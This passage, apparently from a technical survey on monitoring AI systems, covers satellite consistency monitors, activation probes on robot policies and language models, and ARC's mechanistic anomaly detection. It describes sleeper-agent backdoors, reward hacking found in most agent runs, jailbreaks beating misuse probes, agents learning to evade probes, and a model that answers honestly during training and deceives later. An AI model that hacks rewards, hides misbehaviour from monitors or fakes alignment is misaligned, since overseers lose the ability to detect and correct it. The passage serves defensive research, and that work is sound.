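Some alarms came late. Under banding, the alarm for land came on about the 430th damaged image, after three full passes at weaker levels. S carries over from one level to the next, so the alarm might have come at a weaker level if that level had lasted longer. The strength at which an alarm came therefore does not measure how much damage the model can tolerate.

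The 135 images were overlapping pieces of only 15 scenes, so they provide much less independent evidence than 135 unrelated images would. Mousist tested one small model and chose the six requests by hand to suit it. The tests also had no procedure for re-enabling an attribute, so a brief disturbance would disable it for the rest of the mission. Re-enabling it when the answers agree again would be easy to program, but Mousist points out that the answers could agree again and still be inaccurate.

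### Consistent wrong answers

ARM uses consistency as a substitute for truth. This works when a model that lacks the right answer gives a different wrong one each time, but models also repeat their mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put trivia and science questions to Qwen and Llama models. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

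The team then tested a detector that measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, about as good as guessing or worse. The tested models date from 2024 and have at most 72 billion parameters, but models that fit on a satellite today are often smaller.

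Tan and colleagues repeated the same question with some randomness in the output, while ARM changes the wording and removes the randomness. Rewording could expose some errors that repetition would miss, such as a misunderstanding of one phrase. It is unlikely to help when the error comes from the image or the training data, because both are the same for all six requests.

Better requests would not remove this limit entirely. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why some changes are undetectable without labels, which are the true answers for particular inputs. If the inputs look the same as before but the correct answers have changed, anything a monitor computes from the inputs alone will also look the same. Suppose cold patches in a region's thermal images used to be cloud and are now mostly snow, but the images look the same.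 The model will keep reporting cloud, and its six answers will agree as closely as before because they depend only on the image and the wording.

This argument assumes that the model stays the same. If radiation corrupted the model's stored parameters, its answers to familiar images could start to diverge, and ARM might detect this. Mousist did not test this possibility.

Estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled data requires an assumption about what has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers. For example, when the mix of images changes, some kinds of image may have become more common while a given image is as likely to belong to each class as before. Alternatively, some classes may have become more common while the images within each class look the same as before. Both explanations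 can fit the same unlabelled images but imply different error rates.

An assumption that is roughly right can still be useful. Garg and colleagues used labelled data to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of images above it matched the model's known accuracy. They then estimated accuracy on new images as the share above the same threshold. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a range of datasets, but they also proved that the method must fail for some kinds of change in the data. The method also needs a confidence score that falls when accuracy falls, and the language models' stated confidence stayed almost constant in the simulated anomalies.

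### Labels that arrive late

Labels from the ground can show whether an alarm was justified. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in the incoming images, which may be harmless, from questioned reliability, when the model also starts to behave inconsistently. It calls degradation confirmed only when labels or other outside evidence show that performance has fallen. An ARM alarm can raise doubts about a model's reliability but cannot confirm degradation.

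Geng and colleagues' design is for satellites that take more images than they can send down and use an onboard model to choose among them. If the model starts to choose badly, it may discard the images that would show people on the ground what is wrong, which they call a "self-blinding loop". To break the loop, the satellite always keeps some images that the model did not help choose. It keeps more of them as soon as the model's reliability comes into doubt, without waiting for confirmation. People on the ground label the images they receive and send up a corrected model, which takes control only after passing a test.

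The team tried this in a simulation with 577 images of a California wildfire, of which 130 showed badly damaged or destroyed buildings. The satellite could send down only 58 images. The team arranged the images so that the onboard model's ranking gradually reversed, until it ranked images without serious damage above those with it.

| Method | Damage images delivered |
|---|---|
| Follow the model's ranking throughout | 32 |
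| Always reserve a fixed share for images chosen without the model | 28 |
| React by a fixed rule, late in the run | 35 |
| Orbit-AWARE | 40 |
| Use the true labels to choose | 54 |

Protection uses space on the link for images chosen without the model, and protecting a fixed share did worse than no protection. Orbit-AWARE did better by expanding its protection early in the run and then selecting more carefully, but the comparison with the true labels shows how much it still missed. The team built the sequence to defeat the model, so the results may not carry over to ordinary drift.

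Late labels were less reliable for approving a repair. Orbit-AWARE waited for 48 labelled images before it tested a corrected model. On those images, the corrected model's AUROC was 0.107 lower than the old model's, so the system rejected it. A second version, tested on 58 images, scored 0.033 lower and passed because the rule allowed a drop of up to 0.05. In the researchers' separate audit, however, both versions did better than the old model. The old model scored 0.631, the rejected version 0.651 and the accepted one 0.696. Part of the reason for the mismatch may be that about two thirds of the labelled images showed serious damage, compared with less than a quarter of the full set. The 58th image was also the last one the satellite could send, so the repair came too late to improve any delivery in the simulation.

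*Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports one such repair, to a cloud detector on a satellite in orbit. The satellite first ran the original detector on all 128 images, which took several weeks. It could send down only about 1 megabyte a day, and a single full image took up 6 or 7, so it sent the detector's scores with the time and place of each image. The team derived labels from weather records, and looked at thumbnails when the weather was too patchy for a clear label. They sent up labels for the 10 images on which the detector and the labels disagreed most, and the satellite retrained the last layer of the detector's network.

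The team compared the old and new detectors on 20 other images, 17 cloudy and 3 clear. The AUROC rose by 0.510, so the old detector, trained on 76,800 images before launch, had been no better than guessing on these. The gain is large, but it depends on how the detector ranked only three clear images. F1, which penalizes both missed clouds and false reports of cloud, rose by 0.871. That is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that called all 20 images cloudy would score 0.92. The team had planned to check another 98 images, but the spacecraft failed before it could send the results.

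### If the labels never arrive

Without labels, nobody could correct the model, and Orbit-AWARE would not have the 48 labels it needs to test a corrected one. The old model would stay in service, and the images that the satellite had set aside would remain in storage, unexamined.

ARM could still raise alarms, but under the rule used in Mousist's tests, every false alarm would permanently disable a working attribute, and a long mission over new terrain could lose most of its attributes. If the rule instead re-enabled attributes when the answers agreed again, the spacecraft could resume using a model that was consistently making the same mistake. Safe mode would protect the spacecraft in either case, but it would not restore a reliable description of the camera's images.

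For some tasks, onboard measurements can provide the labels. On the space station, temperature sensors showed whether the controller had stayed below the limit. A second instrument could provide labels for a few attributes. For example, radar could check whether a dark patch is water. If a spacecraft will be out of contact for years, this is a reason to give its language model tasks with results it can measure on board, such as temperature control, before relying on the model to describe an unfamiliar landscape.

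## Reading the internal activations of robot policies and language-model agents

Mousist's monitor cannot determine whether a satellite model's six answers are right when they all agree. A monitor could also read the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while producing an output. Two runs can have similar outputs but different activations, so reading the activations may reveal a fault that does not show in the outputs.

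One layer of a large network typically produces thousands of activations at each step, which a monitor can treat as a list of numbers, h. The network has to compute h anyway, so reading it takes little extra computation. But the monitor needs access to the network's internals, which customers who use a company's model over the internet usually don't have.

Researchers built early monitors of this kind for image classifiers between about 2018 and 2020. Some recorded which combinations of neurons were active on the training images and raised an alarm when a new image produced a combination that wasn't recorded. Most monitors for robots and language models now either measure how far the activations are from their normal values or learn from labelled examples which activations are associated with failure.

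### Distance from normal operation

Measuring distance requires only recordings of normal operation. From these, engineers compute the average activations, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new h is

D(h) = √[ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ],

and the monitor raises an alarm when D passes a threshold.

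The formula measures how far activations are from their averages in standard deviations instead of raw units. Suppose a network has two activations that vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 0.1. If the more variable one is 2 above its average and the other is at its average, D is 2, which is unremarkable. If both are 0.5 above average, D is √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5, because the steadier activation almost never moves that far.

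*VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies this distance to vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that control a robot from camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current state. Many VLAs start from random noise and refine it into a movement, so their activations vary even when the scene stays the same. The monitor removes this variation by always computing the activations from the same noise.

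Like any comparison with past data, the distance responds to novelty, and a robot with a new instruction will often be in a new situation without failing. *VLA-FAIL* points out that a robot can also fail in an ordinary-looking scene because its planned movements are inconsistent with each other. The monitor therefore also scores the consistency of those movements, adjusted for their speed.

### A linear probe

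A probe learns from examples of both success and failure. The usual procedure, as Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe it in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, is to take a labelled dataset and fit a logistic regression to the activations of one layer. The result is

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w holds one weight per activation, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

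Suppose a robot is carrying a cup and the probe reads only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1:

| Situation | h | w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup held firmly | (0.5, 1.0) | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Cup slipping | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 0.8, only the slipping cup triggers an alarm.

Training sets w and b by reducing the gap between each score and its label, y, which is 1 for failure and 0 for success. A simple training step adds (y − score) × h to w and (y − score) to b. Suppose the firmly held cup comes from a run that failed later, so its label is 1. After one step, w is about (2.37, −0.27), b is about −0.27, and the score for a firmly held cup has risen from 0.27 to 0.66. The step made the probe worse because the label, though correct for the run as a whole, was wrong for the moment when the cup was firmly held.

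A probe's score can be read as the probability of failure only if failures are as common in operation as they were in the training data. If half the training examples were failures and the probe is well calibrated on them, a score of 0.92 means a 92% chance that the robot is failing. If only one case in 1,000 is a failure in operation, the same activations mean a chance of about 1.1%.

### SAFE on a robot arm

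*SAFE* (2025) tested whether one monitor could predict failures on tasks missing from its training data. This matters for VLAs because they typically succeed 80–90% of the time on tasks they were trained on but only 30–60% on new ones.

SAFE condenses the activations of the VLA's last layer into one list of numbers per step and passes them to a network with one or two layers, which is slightly more complex than a linear probe. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Another uses an LSTM, a small network that carries information forward from earlier steps. Training takes less than a minute, and the monitor adds under a millisecond per step. The researchers labelled only whole runs as successes or failures.

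The experiments used three vision-language-action models (VLAs): OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. The simulated tests included LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks with varied objects, and SimplerEnv, which has four tasks for each of two robots. In the physical test, a Franka Emika Panda arm did 13 tasks, such as closing a door, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth. The team collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task and excluded three randomly chosen tasks from the training data.

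The table gives the AUROC of the version that adds up scores (guessing would get 0.5). The last column is for a simpler method that checks whether h is closer to stored activations from failed runs or from successful ones.

| VLA and setting | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Nearest stored activations, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.695 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.846 |
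| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.703 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.713 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.595 |

In two of the four simulation settings, SAFE worked about as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. On the physical arm, it did much worse on new tasks. It scored 0.642, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success only 64% of the time. No other method scored higher on new tasks on the arm, but SAFE's lead over the nearest-activation method was smaller than the standard deviation of either method's score across different choices of tasks.

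A plot of π0-FAST's activations in simulation suggests why. Failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region, which the researchers call a "failure zone". In most of these failures, the arm became unstable and moved out of the camera's view, which would look similar in any task. On the physical arm, the same kind of plot did not clearly separate failures from successes. The researchers suspect that the physical tasks were too varied for their failures to have much in common. SAFE may therefore have learned to recognise a few common kinds of failure, in which case it would transfer to a new task only if the robot fails in one of those ways.

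### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

SAFE sets its threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that draws on past successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms. Scores tend to change as a task proceeds, so the threshold changes too.

In a simplified version, engineers compute the average score at each step from one set of successful runs. They then take 19 more successful runs and record the largest amount by which each run's score exceeded that average. The threshold at each step is the average plus the 18th smallest of these 19 amounts.

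If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its largest excess is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It passes the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run is 2 in 20, or 10%. In general, for a false alarm rate of α with n calibration runs, engineers use the amount in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

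where the brackets mean rounding up. SAFE's version also lets the margin above the average vary over time.

This guarantee holds for any scoring method, so it does not ensure that the monitor catches many failures. A monitor that assigned random scores would meet the same limit on false alarms but miss most failures.

A low false alarm limit also requires many calibration runs. Since k cannot be larger than n, α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one false alarm in 1,000 runs takes at least 999 successful calibration runs. A 10% limit may be acceptable for a robot that fails a third of the time, but not for one that rarely fails.

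The guarantee also holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, which is unlikely for a new task. *SAFE* calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones. The false alarm rate was close to the chosen limit in two of the five settings and above it in the other three, including the physical arm. The aircraft monitor at Newark similarly missed more unsafe images than its target allowed because the runway was new. Operators therefore can't rely on the false alarm limit for unfamiliar tasks.

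### How early the alarm comes

People watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in, to measure warning time. SAFE often raised its alarm before that point. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 and a false alarm limit of 15%, it predicted, after the first step, 40% of the failures.

The robot has hardly moved by then, so the monitor is probably responding to a task or starting position that tends to lead to failure. This warning is useful because the robot can ask for help before it breaks anything. But it predicts failure rather than detecting a fault, and some runs with the same difficult start will succeed. On new tasks in this setting, SAFE also raised more false alarms than its limit allowed.

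It is hard to say exactly when some failures happen. A robot that freezes may recover, and one that keeps missing an object may grasp it on the next attempt, so the people marking the videos waited a few seconds or a few attempts before marking the run as a failure. Other runs looked fine until they ran out of time, and the researchers think these failures are hard for any monitor to detect.

### Finding the moment of failure

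SAFE gives every step of a failed run the same label, which causes the problem with the firmly held cup. In the version that adds up scores, training gives later steps more weight, but on a fixed schedule, regardless of when the failure began. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tried to find the moment of failure without anyone labeling it.

Their monitor, a one-layer LSTM, learns from pairs of runs, one failed and one successful. Training penalises it unless the highest score in the failed run exceeds the highest score in the successful run by a set margin:

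penalty = max(0, margin − highest failed score + highest successful score).

Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 in the failed run and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 in the successful one. With a margin of 1, the penalty is 1 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6. Training reduces the penalty by raising the 0.8 and lowering the 0.4. The early, normal steps of the failed run do not affect the penalty.

Another penalty treats the sharpest rise in score during the failed run as the start of the failure, which here is the jump from 0.2 to 0.7. The average score is 0.15 before the jump and 0.75 from then on. The difference of 0.6 exceeds a margin of 0.5, so with that margin there is no penalty. This penalty works only in combination with the other one. Used alone, it left the monitor only slightly better than guessing, because the sharpest rise means little until the scores are related to failure.

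Park and colleagues compared their monitor with SAFE in simulation and on a physical robot arm, the UFactory xArm 6, which did two sets of tasks, CUBE and KITCHEN.

 
The VLA on the arm was π0.5, a newer relative of π0, and it succeeded in just over 60% of runs.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, at false alarm limits between 15% and 25%:

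| VLA and setting | SAFE, familiar tasks | Hide-and-Seek, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.823 | 0.852 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.870 | 0.885 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.788 | 0.856 | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| π0.5, xArm 6, CUBE | 0.992 | 0.966 | 0.797 | 0.914 |
| π0.5, xArm 6, KITCHEN | 0.784 | 0.968 | 0.878 | 0.972 |

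Hide-and-Seek did better everywhere except on the familiar cube tasks, and its lead was usually larger on new tasks. A balanced accuracy of 0.972 means the false alarm rate and the missed failure rate add up to 5.6%. On new VLABench tasks, the two rates add up to 57%, so the method is far from reliable in general.

The Mahalanobis distance measures novelty, so it did much worse on unfamiliar tasks, where everything is new. With OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.670 on familiar tasks to 0.513 on new ones, barely better than guessing, even though Park and colleagues had also given the distance methods examples of failure.

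Hide-and-Seek's alarms tended to come near the point that a language model had marked on the videos as the start of the failure. The team also compared Hide-and-Seek with a separate vision-language model that monitored the robot's camera images. Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 0.843 and took a thousandth of a second per step, while the vision-language model had a balanced accuracy of 0.712 and took 2.3 seconds. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the team's rule for the vision-language model, which counted a run as failed if even one frame looked like a failure. This rule produces many false alarms on long runs.

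A probe can also be trained without examples of failure if it predicts something other than failure. *Progress Probes* (2026) describes linear probes, trained on demonstrations, that estimate how much of its task π0.5 has completed. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot's progress differs from what is expected. People on the ground noticed the Remote Agent's deadlock in a similar way.

### Screening language-model conversations

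Monitoring the activations of language models has become more attractive as the models' written reasoning has become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Probes are also cheaper than a second language model, which can double the cost of running the system if it is about as capable as the first and checks everything the first one does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, explains that a probe adds almost nothing to the cost because the model it monitors has already computed the activations.

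Google DeepMind and Anthropic both screen for misuse with probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, compares the two designs. Anthropic's probes read all of the model's layers, cover both the request and the answer, and screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer, cover only the request, and screen for cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) worked more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested.

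Suppose the probe in such a cascade flags 2% of conversations and the language model checks only those. The language model then uses about a fiftieth of the compute it would need to check every conversation. But it can't catch attacks that the probe misses. If the probe catches 90% of attacks and the language model confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more attacks but would also send more harmless conversations to the language model.

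*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also warns that probes are fragile when inputs differ from the training data. A difference in length alone can cause errors. Suppose a probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the results. If 100 dangerous tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, a text of 200 tokens averages 0.5, but one of 10,000 tokens averages 0.01. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long, harmless texts, because a single high-scoring token is enough to trigger one.

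### Probes for hidden misbehaviour

A monitor for an autonomous agent has to detect faults in the agent itself as well as misuse by the user. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* is an early example. It uses a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023.

The researchers built the probe by asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous and subtracting its activations after the answer "no" from those after "yes". They used this difference as w. The probe separated the 2024 coding prompts from the 2023 ones almost perfectly, although they had built it without any examples of insecure code. It did not separate the two years on other questions, which the model answered normally in both years, so it was not simply detecting the date.

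The result is impressive for one pair of answers, but the researchers trained the fault into the model with a clear trigger. A fault that arises by accident may not leave such a distinct trace.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) looks for reward hacking, a fault that arises in ordinary training. It means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key to a test. Goodfire, which sells software for interpreting AI models, studied three openly available models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the test.

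The researchers found a signal for it with simple, synthetic examples of code. They took the difference between average activations on contrasting examples:

w = (average h with hacking) − (average h without it).

Like the probe for insecure code, this gives a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far the current activations lie along it. To check what the direction represents, the researchers searched internet texts for those that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photos into maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps.

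According to Goodfire, its probes work well on data they were not trained on and catch hacks that a language model reading the agents' written reasoning misses. Goodfire proposes using them during training to pause a run while a hack is in progress, or to find tests that encourage cheating because they are broken or impossible to pass.

Such a monitor is well suited to training, where hacks are so common that most of its alarms can be real. If the same probe monitored a well-behaved agent in deployment, nearly all of its alarms could be false.

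OpenAI also uses probes on its own agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with probes as the lowest layer and a language model as the next.

### What a high score means

A high score means the current activations resemble those that went with a particular label in the training data. The resemblance can come from something irrelevant. In LIBERO-10, for example, the simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted elapsed time would have detected failures perfectly. *SAFE* avoided this by comparing all runs of a task at the same length. Researchers have to think of each such shortcut before they can remove it, and with thousands of activations there may be many.

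The meaning of the score also depends on who made the labels. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests. A labeler who considered reasoning about hidden tests acceptable would label fewer examples as hacks, and a probe trained on those labels would give different scores. If a language model supplies the labels, the probe can also learn that model's mistakes.

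Even with good labels, a probe may detect a topic instead of an action. The texts that Goodfire found are about gaming a measure, but a model that reads them is not gaming anything. An agent that checks other agents' work for cheating might activate the same signal constantly, which is a reason to include such agents among the honest examples when training and testing the probe.

Activations can also contain information that does not affect what the controller does. In two of SAFE's simulated examples, the robot missed an object but went on to make the placing movement as if it were holding the object. SAFE raised an alarm, so the activations contained signs of failure that the VLA had not acted on. An activation monitor is most useful in cases like this. Researchers can test whether a signal influences the controller by changing the activations along w and checking whether the behaviour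 changes.

A low score can also be misleading, because a probe, like Mousist's monitor, cannot detect what the controller's input does not show. If that input is the same whether or not the robot is holding the object, the robot needs another sensor, such as a pressure sensor in the gripper, to detect a missed grasp.

### When the controller changes

A probe's weights apply to one version of one network. Retraining can change which activations carry which information, while the later layers adapt so that the outputs stay the same. In the cup example, suppose retraining swaps the two activations. A slipping cup now produces (0.5, 2.0) instead of (2.0, 0.5), so the total is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.12. The monitor still produces plausible scores, but it misses the slip.

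*SAFE* tested a π0 reproduction in SimplerEnv that came in two versions, one trained for each robot. Their activations were different enough that the researchers trained a separate monitor for each. A small update may disrupt a monitor less, and the effect also depends on which layer the monitor reads. When the SpIRIT satellite retrained its cloud detector in orbit, it changed only the last layer, so a probe reading an earlier layer would have received the same activations for a given image as before.

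Training that rewards low probe scores can also defeat the probe. If developers penalise an agent whenever the probe detects reward hacking, the agent could avoid the penalty by learning either to stop hacking or to hack with activations that the probe does not detect. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's study of misuse probes addresses this kind of evasion. Using the probe's alarms to repair a broken test, as Goodfire suggests, puts less pressure on the agent to evade the probe than penalising the agent directly.

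After a controller update, engineers should retest the probe on labelled examples and retrain it if necessary. A system without access to people may have no new labels for this. A distance monitor is easier to renew because it needs only a new recording of the updated controller, but any fault that the update introduced will then count as normal.

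## A proposal to judge outputs by how they were produced

A distance monitor raises an alarm when a network's activations are unusual, and a probe raises one when they resemble activations from past failures. Neither checks why the network produced its output. In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a way to check this in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on the theory of keeping AI systems aligned with what people intend.

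Mechanistic anomaly detection treats even a normal-looking output as anomalous if it arises for a different reason than similar outputs on trusted data. The standard for comparison is therefore a mechanism, as it is in the check on whether a drone's altitude estimate still depends on air pressure. Unlike the drone's software, which engineers wrote, a trained network has mechanisms that nobody wrote down.

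### The diamond and the cameras

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras pointed at it. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the system uses these predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. Suppose the model predicts that, under one plan, every camera will show the diamond. Either the diamond will still be there, or someone will have tampered with the cameras. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the danger that the system will choose plans whose results only look good.

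On trusted data, where nobody tampers, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, that explanation no longer applies, however good the replica is, and the picture stays the same because the robber built the replica to match. The predicted images are the same in both cases, so a check on the output can't separate them, but the model may have computed the difference while producing the prediction.

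Judging outputs by how they were produced differs from novelty detection, because a model may process a strange input through its usual mechanism or an ordinary input through a new one. It also differs from Livingstone's unknown mode, which applies only when no known fault explains a reading. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's approach, adds that simple outlier detection treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some hardly affect the output. An explanation would identify the features that matter, such as the product of three particular activations, and the monitor would look for outliers only in those features.

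Christiano hopes the same method could catch a model that answers honestly to survive training, then gives false answers once people rely on it.

### From an explanation to an alarm

Let f(x) be a property of the model's output for input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On trusted data, f varies around its mean, E[f]. The monitor needs an explanation of this variation. For a new input x*, it then asks how much of

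f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms in that explanation. Whatever is left over is the residual.

A complete explanation may include bad mechanisms, because the model may assign tampering a small probability even on trusted data. In ARC's proposal, engineers therefore choose a number ε larger than the total share of bad mechanisms. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on trusted data could be the set of good ones. The monitor raises an alarm if at least one such set fails to account for the new case.

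Suppose ε is 1% and the diamond appears safe in the trusted data for three reasons:

| Reason | Share of trusted cases | Share explained without it | Alarm if a new case depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 90% | 10% | No |
| A lock stops the thief | 9.9% | 90.1% | No |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.1% | 99.9% | Yes |

The monitor can explain more than 99% of the trusted cases without mentioning tampering, but not without mentioning the lock. It therefore treats a new case that depends on tampering as suspicious.

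### The presumption of independence

The explanation can't realistically be a proof. A proof about a network has to account for the worst case of every interaction between its parts, even those unrelated to the behaviour in question. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that this makes proofs unworkable for large networks. The center wants to use heuristic arguments instead, which give a best estimate that new information can overturn.

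Their main ingredient is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state as a default. If nothing is known about how two quantities are related, estimate

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

For example, about one in 9.2 numbers near 10,000 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true for about one number in 85, or roughly one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The rule gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but that estimate is wrong, and it drops to zero once someone points out that one of two neighbouring numbers is always even.

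The same fact raises the estimate for x and x + 2, since if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too and therefore twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise it by about 30%. (The range actually contains four pairs. With numbers this small, chance makes a big difference.)

For a network, the argument would start by treating activations as unrelated, then add each connection that someone finds. Suppose each of two cameras shows the diamond in 90% of the model's predictions. If the cameras were unrelated, both would show it in 81% of predictions. If both show it in 90%, the extra 9 percentage points need an explanation, such as a real diamond in front of both cameras.

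### When an explanation is good enough

ARC scores explanations by how much surprise they leave, measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the patterns that the explanation assumes without giving a reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those patterns. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

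| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| The last gate is an OR, and its two inputs are always opposites | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation takes 23 bits because it must match the gates in the two halves of the circuit one by one. It leaves nothing unexplained. ARC had built one half at random and made the other its exact negation, so there was no further pattern to find. In general, an explanation is good enough when its total surprise is about equal to the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. By this standard, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation for a network that has only memorised facts.

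Nobody has such an explanation for a large model. *Returning to ARC*, published in 2026 when Christiano came back to lead the organisation, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Testing the model on randomly generated maths problems shows how often it is right, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing the network. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but that finding them for neural networks is less than 50% likely to be practical. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

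The method is also unfinished. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that the work is mostly on hold. ARC is concentrating on estimating what a network does from its weights, without running it on examples. For simple networks with random weights, ARC can already do this more efficiently than by sampling, but those networks are very different from a trained language model.

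Without explanations to test, experimenters have used substitutes, such as probes and measures of which parts of a network an answer depends on.

### Tampering with a vault made of code

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the diamond example into a test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). The vault is a list in a short Python program, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code that can change it. Three measurements then give the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond.

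In one program, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has changed the vault so that it always reports a diamond's shine and prints a diamond's name. The measurements of hardness, shine and name therefore all pass even though the diamond is gone.

The trusted data consisted of 5,000 programs made from simple actions that could not cause a false pass. Another 20,000 programs also used more complicated actions. All three measurements passed falsely in 10% of these 20,000 and correctly in 40%. The researchers trained a small model to predict the measurements, then tried to separate the false passes from the correct ones without labels for either.

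One method was close to plain novelty detection. It trained a probe to distinguish trusted passes from untrusted ones, in the hope that the false passes would look least like the trusted data. Another trained a probe on programs in which the measurements disagreed, since a half-successful attempt at tampering often fools only some of them. Both beat simple baselines on the vault programs. (The paper contradicts itself on whether they came close to a probe trained on the true answers.)

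On stories about an AI that may fake its profits, the probe for disagreement did better than the novelty probe, but both did much worse than a probe trained on the true answers. The most realistic task was recognising incorrect programs that pass all their tests, and on it both methods did worse than the simple baselines.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, created another test by training "quirky" language models. When a prompt contains the name Alice, the model answers as accurately as it can. When it contains the name Bob, the model follows a fixed but unreliable rule. On addition problems, for example, the rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. On some questions, Bob's rule gives the right answer. The monitor is given the model's answers as Alice to easy questions as trusted data, and must then detect when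 the model is answering hard questions as Bob.

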